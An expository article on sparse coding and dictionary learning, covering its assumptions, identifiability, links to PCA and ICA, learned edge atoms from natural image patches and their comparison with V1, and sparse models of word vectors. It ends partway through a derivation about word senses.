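# Sparse coding and dictionary learning as a generative model of images, text and neural network features

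## The sparse generative model and what it assumes

Sparse coding is a statistical model in which each observation is a weighted sum of a few elements from a large, fixed collection, plus noise. The collection is called the dictionary, and its elements are called atoms. Dictionary learning means estimating the dictionary from the observations alone. The model became prominent largely through research on vision. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) asked whether the primary visual cortex encodes natural scenes this way. Later researchers applied the model to word vectors and then to the internal activity of neural networks, hoping that the atoms would be the things a network represents.

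In symbols the model is

x = As + noise.

Here x is one observation, a column of n numbers. The dictionary A is a matrix with n rows and m columns, and each column, called an atom, is a vector of unit length. The code s holds m coefficients, one per atom, of which at most k are non-zero. The atoms with non-zero coefficients form the code's support. Multiplied out, the equation is x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₘaₘ + noise, where nearly all the coefficients are zero. The N observations in a data set each have their own code but share one A. The dictionary is overcomplete when m is larger than n, which is usually the case here. *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999) uses the same letters in its model of images. The model is generative because it describes how the data could have arisen, by drawing a sparse code, multiplying it by A and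 adding noise.

For an image, x might list the brightness of each pixel in a 12 by 12 patch, so n is 144. Each atom is then also a small picture, and the model assumes that adding together a handful of these pictures, each scaled by some amount, reproduces the patch. For text, x can be a word vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm assigns to a word, for instance by learning to predict nearby words. The vector for "mole" would be a sum of a few directions, perhaps one each for small mammals, skin, chemistry and espionage, and thousands of other words would reuse the same directions in other combinations.

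The neural network case needs a little more vocabulary. A network processes its input in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, the activation. Each coordinate of that vector is the output of one neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, such as the presence of an elephant or the fact that a sentence is in French. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, list the names that different fields give to roughly this idea: sources, factors of variation, latent variables, concepts. They also recall an old distinction between local coding, where one neuron stands for one concept, and distributed coding, where a concept is a pattern across many neurons. The sparse model leaves room for both. It identifies a feature with an atom, that is, with a direction in the space of activations, and the feature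 belongs to a single neuron only if its atom happens to point along that neuron's axis. With m greater than n there cannot be a separate neuron for every feature, a situation that interpretability researchers call superposition. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states the resulting research programme as an inverse problem: given the activations, recover the directions and the sparse coefficients. (An SAE is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns such a dictionary.)

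### What the equation takes for granted

The boldest assumption is probably that causes add linearly. When two causes are both present, the observation must be the sum of what each would have produced alone. This is false for the pixels of whole objects, since an elephant hides whatever stands behind it, while adding two photographs gives a double exposure. Klindt and colleagues tested whether addition works better inside a network. They took generated images of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of the two together, and passed all three through ViT-B/16, an image-recognition network. Then they added the activations for the separate images and compared the sum with the activation for the joint image. Across ten further examples, the sum matched the joint image better than the two separate images matched each other (p < 10⁻⁵), while the same test on raw pixels found no effect (p ≈ 0.88). This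 is encouraging, but ten examples with two things in each are weak evidence for a claim about sums of dozens of features.

Sparse coding takes its name from the assumption that few atoms are active at once. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, express this as a general belief about the world, that only a small fraction of all the factors that could matter bear on any given observation. The assumption can take a hard or a soft form. The hard form caps the number of non-zero coefficients at k. The soft form, which Lewicki and Olshausen use, gives each coefficient a probability distribution with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so the coefficient is usually negligible and occasionally large. They choose the Laplacian, whose density falls off as exp(−θ|s|). A draw from a Laplacian is almost never exactly zero, so the two forms are different models, and a result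 about one does not automatically carry over to the other.

Most versions also assume that the coefficients are independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about any other. This is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, give the example of a pair of variables that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. The variables are uncorrelated, yet whenever one is non-zero the other must be zero. This pair is a one-sparse code, and it shows a small inconsistency in the usual assumptions. If every observation uses exactly k atoms, then learning that one atom is active makes the others slightly less likely to be active, so the coefficients are not strictly independent. With thousands of atoms and a small k, this hardly matters. A more serious concern is that real-world features tend to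 occur together, such as whiskers with fur or wheels with roads. The title of *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* suggests a similar criticism.

The model also assumes that all observations share one dictionary. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning*, stress that each observation may still have a different support, the set of atoms it uses. They call this adaptive dimension reduction, since each observation lies in its own low-dimensional space. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) includes the same condition in its statement of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that activations are linear combinations of feature vectors, by requiring a constant weight matrix. In a network, this means that "pink" must be the same direction whatever object is pink. Klindt and colleagues express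 this as an equation in which the activation for a pink ball minus that for a ball roughly equals the activation for a pink elephant minus that for an elephant.

Finally, the model assumes that the noise is small and unstructured. Lewicki and Olshausen take it to be Gaussian, which is a reasonable description of measurement error in a camera or microphone. Activations have no measurement error because the network computes them, so the noise term must stand for everything the dictionary misses, which may be large or structured. The generative model as a whole is also harder to justify for activations. Two speakers exist before a microphone mixes their voices, but it is much less clear that a list of features exists before a network computes anything. Klindt and colleagues concede that the assumption that it does is "somewhat controversial", liken it to belief in a Platonic reality, and note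 that a weaker reading, in which features are whatever one can extract from the data, is more widely accepted.

### Finding the code and finding the dictionary

The model poses two problems, and they differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose first that someone hands over A, and the task is to find the code s for a given x. Even this has no unique solution without further assumptions. The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary are linearly dependent, so many codes give the same As, and the noise is unknown as well. Lewicki and Olshausen therefore look for the most probable code, which under their assumptions is the s that minimises

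(λ/2)‖x − As‖² + θ(|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₘ|).

The left-hand term penalises a poor fit, with λ equal to one over the noise variance, and the right-hand term is the Laplacian prior after taking logarithms. Counting the non-zero coefficients would be more faithful to the hard definition of sparsity, but finding the code with the lowest count is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The sum of absolute values, the L1 norm, is the standard substitute, because the problem then becomes convex and an algorithm cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. (Bengio and colleagues mention that one can question the probabilistic reading of the L1 penalty; the optimisation itself does not depend on it.)

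The inferred code is a nonlinear function of x, even though x is a linear function of the code, because the atoms compete to explain x. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a homeowner who hears a burglar alarm and fears a break-in, then relaxes on hearing that there was a small earthquake, which explains the alarm away. Similarly, once one atom accounts for a patch, the coefficients of its near neighbours drop to zero, however closely they resemble the patch. A sparse autoencoder replaces the optimisation that finds the code with a single pass through a trained encoder, which is faster but may give a worse code.

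In dictionary learning, the dictionary A is unknown as well as the codes. Lewicki and Olshausen choose the A that makes the observed images most probable on average, taking into account every code that could have produced them. A simpler and very common method alternates between computing all N codes with A fixed and improving A with the codes fixed. Each step can be a convex problem, but the joint problem is not, so the procedure can settle on a poor dictionary. Lewicki and Olshausen compare finding the code to perception and finding the dictionary to learning, whether over a lifetime or over evolution. Most of what follows concerns the dictionary, since nobody knows the atoms of a language model in advance.

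### Why sparsity is needed

Take any invertible m by m matrix W. Replace the dictionary A by AW⁻¹, and replace every code s by Ws. Then

(AW⁻¹)(Ws) = As,

and the new pair fits every observation exactly as well as the old one. There are infinitely many such W, and collecting more data removes none of them. Without some condition on the codes, the question "what is the dictionary?" has no answer.

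Requiring sparse codes rules out most choices of W, because a typical W turns a sparse code into a dense one. If s has a single non-zero entry, then Ws is a multiple of one column of W. For Ws to be one-sparse whichever entry of s is non-zero, each column of W must contain a single non-zero number. An invertible matrix with such columns can only reorder and rescale the entries of s. The same conclusion holds for any k below m, provided W must keep every k-sparse code k-sparse.

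The shuffling and rescaling never go away. Hyvärinen and Oja give the argument in terms of the sum s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …. Doubling an atom and halving its coefficient changes nothing, and neither does flipping the sign of both or writing the terms in another order. For the order, W is a permutation matrix P, and x = (AP⁻¹)(Ps). Convention settles the scale by giving all atoms unit length. Bengio and colleagues point out that an L1 penalty is useless without some such rule, since one could stretch the atoms, shrink the coefficients in proportion and make the penalty as small as one likes. Requiring non-negative coefficients settles the sign. Nothing settles the order, so anyone who compares two dictionaries must first pair up their atoms. These ambiguities are harmless, and a dictionary counts as identifiable when the data and the assumptions determine it up to order, sign and scale. (Whether sparsity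 does determine it is a further question. An overcomplete dictionary may have rivals that no W connects to it, and theorems about the spark and the mutual coherence of A, two measures of how close the atoms are to being redundant, deal with those.)

A Gaussian prior on the codes cannot determine the dictionary. Suppose the coefficients are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one, and let R be any rotation of the m-dimensional space of codes. The density of s depends only on its length, which R preserves, so Rs has the same distribution as s. The dictionaries A and AR⁻¹ therefore generate the same distribution of observations. In both cases x is Gaussian, with covariance AAᵀ plus the noise covariance, because (AR⁻¹)(AR⁻¹)ᵀ = AAᵀ. Even an infinite sample would determine nothing about A beyond AAᵀ. This is what Lewicki and Olshausen mean when they say that a Gaussian prior can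 describe only second-order structure, and they choose a different prior for this reason, since natural images are far from Gaussian.

The leftover W also appears in current work on neural networks. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) starts from theorems showing that an optimal neural population recovers the hidden variables of its data only up to an arbitrary linear transformation, then uses a sparse generative model to recover the individual variables. Klindt and colleagues' identifiability theory likewise gives a linear map from features to activations, which they then use sparse coding to undo.

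### Three atoms in the plane

A small example makes all of this visible. Let n be 2 and m be 3, with unit-length atoms at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, √3/2).

The vectors satisfy a₁ + a₃ = a₂. If the observation x equals a₂, without noise, then the codes (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both reproduce it. More generally, (t, 1 − t, t) reproduces it for every number t. The table compares three of these codes.

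| Code | Non-zero entries | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

Minimising either the number of non-zero entries or the L1 norm selects (0, 1, 0). A Gaussian prior favours the smallest sum of squares, so it selects the last row, which spreads a point lying exactly on one atom over all three. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, draw the same contrast with three axes in a plane, and conclude that the prior on the coefficients removes the redundancy of an overcomplete dictionary. The example also shows explaining away. The cosine of x with each of a₁ and a₃ is 1/2, so a detector that only measured similarity would report all three atoms, while the sparse code uses only a₂.

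The sparser code may not be the one that generated the point. If a process had activated a₁ and a₃ at equal strength, it would have produced the same point, and the preference for sparsity would select the wrong code with no indication of the error. A limit of two active atoms excludes no points in a plane, because any two non-parallel atoms can produce every point in it.

Now suppose that A is unknown and only the points are given. If each observation uses one atom, with a coefficient of either sign, all the points fall on three lines through the origin, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and the dictionary can be read off a scatter plot. If the coefficients are instead independent Gaussians with variance one, the points form a cloud with covariance AAᵀ. For these atoms AAᵀ is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so the cloud is round. We can't recover the directions of the atoms, or even their number,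 because atoms at 10, 70 and 130 degrees would produce the same cloud, and so would two perpendicular atoms with coefficients of variance 1.5.

Real codes should lie somewhere between these extremes, and Lewicki and Sejnowski tested one such case. They mixed three sources, and then four, into two dimensions. They drew the coefficients from an exponential distribution, so every source was active in every point and the data did not fall along clean lines. Starting from random vectors, their algorithm found the directions of the true atoms in all cases, typically in fewer than 20 iterations, though it estimated their lengths less precisely. Laplacian coefficients gave the same results. So dictionary learning can work when most coefficients are small but not zero, at least in two dimensions with a few atoms and data that fit the model. They add that recovery of the sources will be limited, because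 reducing three numbers to two loses information. One can therefore learn the dictionary correctly and still be unable to find the true code of a given point.

### Neighbouring linear models

Several older methods also write data as a dictionary times a code, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the code. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds orthogonal directions along which the data vary most. It uses only the covariance, which is the right summary for Gaussian data, and it yields at most n directions. If the one-sparse points in the plane use the three atoms equally often, with coefficients of mean zero and variance 3, their covariance is again 1.5 times the identity. The round cloud has the same covariance, so PCA cannot distinguish it from points on the three lines.

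At the other extreme, clustering methods such as k-means represent each observation by its nearest centre, using a code with a single entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. This code is sparse, but it cannot represent strength or combine centres, so a patch with two edges needs a centre of its own. Bengio and colleagues point out that the number of regions a clustering can distinguish grows only in proportion to the number of centres, whereas a sparse code reuses its atoms in different combinations. With 1,000 atoms and five active at a time, there are about eight trillion possible supports.

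Independent component analysis (ICA) is the method most closely related to sparse coding. Its textbook problem is to separate the voices of two speakers recorded by two microphones, each of which picks up a different mixture. Hyvärinen and Oja write the basic model as x = As, with no noise and as many components as dimensions, so that A is square and its inverse recovers the code. The components must be independent and non-Gaussian (one may be Gaussian), but they need not be sparse. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, names non-Gaussianity as the fundamental difference from classical multivariate methods. Coefficients spread evenly over an interval are not sparse, but they still reveal the atoms, because in two dimensions the data fill a parallelogram whose edges point along them. The rotation argument therefore applies to Gaussian codes in particular, and sparsity is one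 of several ways to avoid it.

Basic ICA cannot learn more atoms than there are dimensions. Given the three lines in the plane, it could return at most two directions. A version that searches for the most non-Gaussian direction by kurtosis, the classical measure of heavy tails, would not find even those, because at this spacing the kurtosis is the same in every direction. Lewicki and Sejnowski present their method as a generalisation of ICA to the overcomplete case. There, A has more columns than rows and so has no inverse, and each code must again be found by search. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that a linear map can adequately link truly independent factors to complex real-world data, an objection that applies to both ICA and sparse coding.

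## Natural image patches: edges learned from sparsity

The best-known success of the sparse model is with small patches cut from photographs of natural scenes, and the idea behind it came from neuroscience. Olshausen's lecture slides on the visual cortex, *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, trace it to Fred Attneave in 1954 and Horace Barlow in 1961, who held that nervous systems should exploit the statistical dependencies in sensory signals. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so coding each pixel separately is redundant. An efficient code would keep the information in the image and make its coefficients as independent of one another as possible.

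Neuroscientists already knew that each simple cell in the mammalian primary visual cortex (V1) responds to a particular pattern of light and dark, called its receptive field. These fields are localised (each covers a small region), oriented, and bandpass (each responds to detail within a certain range of scales). Several groups had trained learning algorithms on natural images to try to derive such fields. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field judged that none of the resulting sets had all three properties and could also represent every image.

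Principal component analysis (PCA) was one of the methods that failed. On patches of 8 by 8 pixels, it gives 64 components, most of which spread over the whole patch and don't resemble any known receptive field. The first few have an orientation, but edges are not the cause, because Olshausen and Field obtained identical-looking components from cloudy noise images with the same amplitude spectrum but scrambled phases. PCA uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, while an edge is a relation among many pixels at once. According to *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026), David Field argued in 1994 that a code for such structure needs units that are inactive for most inputs and respond strongly to a particular structure.

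Sparsity and independence are connected through entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. The sum of the coefficients' individual entropies is at least their joint entropy, and equals it only if the coefficients are independent. So if the code preserves the information in the image, lowering the individual entropies makes the coefficients less dependent on each other. A coefficient that is nearly always close to zero has low entropy, and Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images can be encoded with such coefficients.

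### From the prior to the objective

Olshausen and Field first wrote their objective as a cost, with one term for lost information and another for lack of sparseness. Later that year Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, showed how it follows from the generative model x = As + noise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every pixel, the probability of a patch given its code is proportional to exp(−‖x − As‖²/2σ²). If the coefficients are independent and each has a density proportional to exp(−θS(sᵢ)), for some function S that grows away from zero, the prior is the product of those densities. Multiplying the two probabilities, taking the negative logarithm and rescaling by 2σ² leaves

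E = ‖x − As‖² + μ[S(s₁) + S(s₂) + … + S(sₘ)], with μ = 2σ²θ.

The squared error comes from the Gaussian noise, and the penalty comes from the sparse prior. More noise or a sharper prior raises μ and makes the code sparser. Setting S(s) = |s| gives the L1 objective of the previous section. Olshausen and Field also tried log(1 + s²), which corresponds to a Cauchy prior, and −exp(−s²), and got qualitatively similar results. These two penalties are not convex, so the search for a code can end in a local minimum.

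The best dictionary is again the one that makes the observed patches most probable, and the probability of a patch is an integral over all possible codes,

P(x|A) = ∫ P(x|s, A) P(s) ds,

and with hundreds of coefficients nobody can compute it directly. Olshausen's approximation assumes that the noise is small, so that the integrand is concentrated around its highest point, and puts the height of that point in place of the integral. The most probable code then stands in for the whole posterior distribution, and learning means choosing the A with the lowest average value of E, where E takes its minimum over s for each patch separately.

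### The two alternating steps

For each patch the algorithm first finds the code with A held fixed. Gradient descent changes each coefficient at the rate

aᵢ·(x − As) − (μ/2)S′(sᵢ),

where the dot denotes an inner product and S′ is the slope of the penalty. The term aᵢ·x measures how well the atom matches the patch, and −aᵢ·As subtracts what the active atoms already account for. The penalty pulls the coefficient towards zero.

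With the codes fixed, the algorithm then moves every atom a little way along

⟨sᵢ(x − As)⟩,

the residual multiplied by that atom's coefficient and averaged over many patches. An atom that was active when the reconstruction fell short moves towards the missing part, and an atom that was silent stays where it is. (Later theorists proved that versions of this alternation recover the true dictionary under stated conditions. The 1996 algorithm had no such guarantee.)

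Two overlapping edges illustrate the first step. Let a₁ and a₂ be unit-length atoms that depict edges at the same place with slightly different tilts and have a cosine of 0.8. Use the L1 penalty with μ = 0.2. If the patch is exactly a₁, both coefficients begin to rise from zero, because the patch's inner product with a₂ is 0.8. But as s₁ grows, it subtracts 0.8s₁ from the input to s₂. Once s₁ reaches 0.9, that input has dropped to 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 that the penalty subtracts, so s₂ returns to zero. The final code is (0.9, 0), and a₁ is said to explain away a₂. If the patch contains both edges, so that x = a₁ + a₂, its inner product with each atom is 1.8, but each coefficient in the sparse code is about 0.94. In their 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field proposed this competition between atoms as an explanation for the mild nonlinearities that physiologists had measured in simple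 cells.

Longer atoms allow smaller coefficients and so a lower penalty, and the same example shows how the algorithm lengthens them. The code (0.9, 0) leaves a residual of 0.1a₁, so the second step adds a small multiple of a₁ to a₁, and the atom grows with every repetition. Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki, in *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture*, describe this growth as a consequence of using only the peak of the posterior. Olshausen and Field prevented the growth by rescaling the atoms during learning so that all the coefficients kept the same variance.

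### What the patches produced

Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Most of the variance in such pictures lies in smooth, large-scale changes of brightness, which would dominate the squared error, so they first applied a filter that evens out the variance across scales and removes the finest detail. They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels and trained 192 atoms from random starting values, updating them after every 100 patches. The dictionary settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. It is not overcomplete by pixel count, since n is 256, but the filter removes some of those dimensions, and Olshausen and Field compare the number of atoms with the effective dimensionality of the input.

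Nearly all the learned atoms were small edges or bars with a definite position, orientation and scale; a few low-frequency atoms filled the patch. Together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. Training also made the coefficients sparser. Their kurtosis rose from 7.0 with the initial random atoms to 20, and their entropy fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, at a reconstruction error of 10 per cent of the image variance. The random atoms are a necessary baseline because inference with a sparsity penalty produces a peaked coefficient distribution with any dictionary.

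Given the assumptions of linearity and sparsity, the edges come from the photographs rather than the algorithm. Olshausen and Field checked this by running the algorithm on three artificial data sets whose atoms they knew. Images in the first set were sums of a few bright pixels, and images in the second were sums of a few gratings that each filled the frame. The third set used overlapping Gabor functions, which are gratings that fade out away from a centre and resemble simple-cell receptive fields. Starting from random values, the algorithm recovered the atoms of each set.

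### Lewicki and Sejnowski's approximation

Replacing an integral by its highest point ignores how wide the peak is. Lewicki and Sejnowski reported that the 1996 method tends to break down when the noise is low or the dictionary is highly overcomplete, and they fitted a Gaussian around the peak instead. This gives

log P(x|A) ≈ constant + log P(ŝ) − ‖x − Aŝ‖²/(2σ²) − ½ log det H,

where ŝ is the most probable code and H holds the second derivatives of the negative log posterior there. A large determinant means a narrow peak, with little volume under it. If the atoms grow, a small change in the code changes the reconstruction more and the peak narrows, so the last term counteracts the runaway growth. Lewicki and Olshausen, who applied the method to images, could therefore drop the rescaling step.

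The approximation can also be used to compare dictionaries by the number of bits they need to encode the data. Fewer bits are better because, by Shannon's source coding theorem, a model that assigns higher probability to the data permits a shorter code. On recorded speech in segments of 64 samples, Lewicki and Sejnowski's learned dictionary of 128 atoms needed 2.19 bits per sample, against 3.86 for a Fourier dictionary of the same size. Lewicki and Olshausen also compared dictionaries by bit count on 8-by-8-pixel image patches, using both the model's probability and the measured entropy of the coefficients.

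| Dictionary | Atoms | Bits per pixel, from probability | Bits per pixel, from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 64 | 4.69 | 4.11 |
| ICA | 64 | 4.80 | 4.71 |
| PCA | 64 | 5.43 | 5.22 |
| Fourier | 64 | 5.48 | 5.34 |
| Single pixels | 64 | 5.79 | 5.77 |
| Learned | 128 | 6.28 | 6.81 |
| Fourier | 128 | 7.35 | 7.89 |

With 64 atoms, the learned dictionary performs best on both measures here. Its entropy figure on the photographs is slightly lower than JPEG's, which was about 4.36 bits at similar precision. As expected, the learned dictionary does badly on artificial images made of independent pixels, where it needs 7.45 bits by the probability measure, compared with 4.89 for the single-pixel dictionary.

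Lewicki and Sejnowski (2000), in *Learning Overcomplete Representations*, argue that extra atoms can approximate the data distribution better and so make codes more efficient. But on these patches, doubling the number of atoms to 128 made the code longer, by about 1.6 bits per pixel on one measure and 2.7 on the other. The speech result doesn't test the effect of extra atoms, since both of its dictionaries had 128. Lewicki and Olshausen think the likely reason for the longer code is the assumption that coefficients are independent, which becomes less accurate as atoms multiply and overlap. They also found that the Laplacian prior did not fit the observed coefficients particularly well.

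### Are photographs sums of independent edges?

If natural images really came from the model, the coefficients of a well-fitted dictionary would be independent. They are not. Olshausen's 1996 memo already mentions natural images as a case where an independent linear code may be unattainable, and suggests a prior that includes interactions between coefficients. JPEG's good showing makes the same point from the engineering side: it starts from a Fourier-type basis, which does poorly in the table, and recovers the loss by exploiting dependencies among the coefficients. (Features inside neural networks turn out to be dependent too.)

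Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much edge filters improve an image code. They compared the oriented filters that ICA learns with filters from a random decorrelation, which removes pairwise correlations and has no preference for edges. ICA removed only about 3 per cent more redundancy, for both grey and colour images. For a given reconstruction error, ICA needed more bits than PCA.

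They then fitted a spherically symmetric model, which has no preferred directions. After decorrelation, its density depends only on the length of the vector, which is roughly the overall contrast of the patch. With two parameters, it fitted the data significantly better than the independent model behind ICA. This is a problem for reading the atoms as causes of the image, because a spherically symmetric distribution is unchanged by rotation and so, like the Gaussian, cannot determine a dictionary. Photographs cannot have exactly this symmetry, since ICA reliably finds edges in them, but modelling the departure from it seems to save few bits.

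Earlier studies had put the gain from ICA at around 20 per cent for grey images and above 100 per cent for colour, and Lewicki and Olshausen's table also shows a clear gap between ICA and PCA. Eichhorn and colleagues say that many of those reports give too little detail to explain the disagreement, and they published their own code and data. Their comparison covers linear filters with as many outputs as inputs. It does not test an overcomplete dictionary with competitive inference, though the 128-atom result gives little reason to expect a much larger gain from one.

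The atoms are also very alike, which is a separate problem. Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2018), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, observe that a typical dictionary consists mostly of one edge detector repeated at many positions, scales and orientations. Ordinary sparse coding must learn every copy separately. They built a version that learns a single small picture and generates the dictionary by shifting, rotating and stretching it. When they trained this model on 5,000 small colour photographs of everyday objects, the picture it learned was an edge, and 100 training images were more than enough to learn it. For the same reconstruction error on new images, the model needed about half as many non-zero coefficients as standard sparse coding. In standard dictionaries with 2,000 or 4,000 atoms, many of the atoms were copies of whole training images.

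The comparison somewhat favours the factored model, because Bergstra and colleagues specified the transformations in advance and 5,000 images are few for fitting 4,000 free atoms. Still, it changes how we should interpret a learned atom. Position, orientation and scale vary continuously, and a dictionary can sample them at only a finite number of points. Two training runs could sample different points and describe images equally well, in which case an individual atom would reflect the sampling more than any distinct cause in the world.

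Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki had also built repetition into the dictionary, because the standard method cannot capture structure larger than a small patch. They learned a few functions and repeated them across positions and scales. The learned functions were rotated versions of one another. With four functions, the reconstruction had a signal-to-noise ratio of 11.9 decibels, compared with 11.2 and 11.4 for two standard wavelet bases at the same bit rate. Olshausen and colleagues call the improvement modest, and it disappeared at higher compression.

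### Simple cells and sparse codes

The model reproduces the general form of V1 receptive fields but misses some of the measurements. Olshausen and Field's atoms had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency) and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide. For simple cells, Olshausen and Field gave a bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2. Lewicki and Olshausen's atoms had a similarly low ratio, 1.2 to 1.3, but their bandwidth was too broad, at 1.7 to 1.8 octaves. Most of their atoms also had high spatial frequencies, whereas most recorded cells prefer middle or low ones. Some of the mismatch may come from the comparison itself. Physiologists may have missed many cells tuned to fine detail, which are harder to isolate, and an atom is not quite the same thing as a receptive field. When Olshausen and Field mapped their model's responses with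 single spots, as a physiologist would, the fields closely resembled the atoms but were somewhat more selective, because the atoms compete. Their 1996 model does not address direction selectivity or the strongly nonlinear cells at later stages of the visual pathway.

Recordings can test sparsity more directly. In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, Vinje and Gallant recorded from V1 neurons in awake macaques while the animals viewed natural scenes or stimuli that imitated natural viewing. They studied the area around a cell's classical receptive field, where light does not drive the cell by itself but can change its response to light inside the field. Stimulating this surround made individual neurons fire more selectively and sparsely, made the population's response sparser, and strongly decorrelated pairs of neurons.

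This is roughly what we would expect from explaining away, since extra context lets some units account for structure that others would otherwise represent. Vinje and Gallant found both excitatory and suppressive effects, which the model allows because atoms with a negative inner product raise each other's coefficients. But many mechanisms could make firing sparser, and the recordings do not show that the cortex minimises E or anything close to it.

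Researchers still disagree about how much the theory explains. *Binary Sparse Codes* counts Vinje and Gallant's recordings as direct evidence that the brain uses sparse codes, along with measurements from the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) also describes growing experimental support, and mentions a newer method that samples the code instead of taking only the most probable one, which allows the level of sparsity to be learned along with the dictionary. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) extends the same generative model to colour, where each observation has three dimensions. Eichhorn and colleagues, however, conclude that orientation selectivity is unlikely to be critical for reducing redundancy. V1 might still use a sparse code for some other purpose. Olshausen's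 slides point out that a sparse code is easier to read out than a dense one and can represent many more combinations than a code with one unit per object.

Even a perfect match to V1 would be evidence about brains, not evidence that images are sums of sparse, independent atoms. The tests on artificial data establish that the algorithm returns Gabor functions when Gabor functions generated the images, but not that Gabor functions generated the images whenever the algorithm returns them. Other assumptions lead to much the same edges. Lewicki and Olshausen cite two groups who assumed no noise; one used a less sparse prior, and the other looked for non-Gaussian directions. Patches drawn from the fitted model would also look unlike photographs. Because the coefficients are independent, a patch would contain a few edges scattered at random, and nothing in the prior would make them line up into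 the outline of a leaf or a stone.

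## Word vectors: senses as sparse combinations of shared directions

The simplest sparse model of text is a model of word counts, which can be added together even though words are discrete symbols and can't be superimposed like photographs. In 2003 David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan proposed latent Dirichlet allocation, the best-known topic model. A topic here is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. For example, a cooking topic might give "oven" and "garlic" a probability of one half each, and a football topic might do the same for "goal" and "league". To generate a document, the model first draws topic proportions. For each word, it then picks a topic according to those proportions and draws the word from that topic. A document that is three-quarters cooking and one-quarter football would on average contain 37.5 per cent "oven", 37.5 per cent "garlic", and 12.5 per cent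 each of "goal" and "league".

This topic model fits the equation x = As + noise. Here x lists the word frequencies in one document, the columns of A are the topics, s holds the topic proportions, and the noise comes from drawing a finite number of words. The proportions follow a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. With suitable settings, it puts most of the total on a few topics, so the code is sparse in the soft sense that most entries are close to zero but not exactly zero.

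The topic model still differs from sparse coding of images in three ways. Topics can only add words, whereas image atoms can have negative coefficients, which turn a bright bar into a dark one and let atoms cancel each other. The topic proportions can't be independent because they sum to one, so a larger share for one topic leaves less for the others. And a topic model normally has far fewer topics than vocabulary words, so its dictionary is not overcomplete.

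A topic model handles an ambiguous word by giving it a high probability in several topics, so "tie" could be common under both clothing and football. Other algorithms give "tie" a single vector of, for example, 300 numbers. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) argues that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions, one for each major sense, and that sparse coding can find them. The general feeling had been that such a vector conflates the meanings beyond recovery. In this use of the model, each observation is a word instead of a document.

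### Text as a random walk

The theory behind this claim starts from a model of text in Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*. At any point, a text has a discourse vector c, which lives in the same n-dimensional space as the word vectors and represents what the text is about. The discourse vector drifts slowly, in a random walk, and at each step the model emits a word w with probability

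P(w|c) = exp(c·v_w) / Z_c,

where v_w is the vector of w and Z_c is the sum of exp(c·v) over the whole vocabulary. Words whose vectors point along c are much more likely than others. Since c barely moves from one word to the next, such words tend to occur near each other. Grammar plays no part, and within a short window the order of the words doesn't matter.

When Arora and colleagues fitted the model to Wikipedia, a typical discourse vector concentrated its probability on about 100 words, few enough for a reader to guess the subject. People saw two discourses as similar when their vectors had an inner product of at least 0.85, and as quite different when it was 0.5 or less.

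The most important assumption is that word vectors are spread fairly uniformly through the space. This makes Z_c almost the same for every direction of c, which makes the calculations manageable. For the work on senses, the model draws c from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ and keeps it fixed for a window of L words. Since c can now vary in length, the approximation becomes Z_c ≈ Z exp(‖c‖²), where Z is a constant.

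Suppose we know only that a window contains w. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of c is proportional to

exp(c·v_w − ‖c‖² − ½cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

This is a Gaussian, and its mean is (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹v_w. If we instead see all L words of the window, the same calculation gives a mean of (Σ⁻¹ + 2LI)⁻¹(v₁ + … + v_L). Averaging this second estimate over all the windows that contain w must return the first one, because both are then the expected discourse given that w occurs. Setting them equal yields the theorem:

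v_w ≈ B × (average of the word vectors in windows containing w), with B = L(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2LI)⁻¹.

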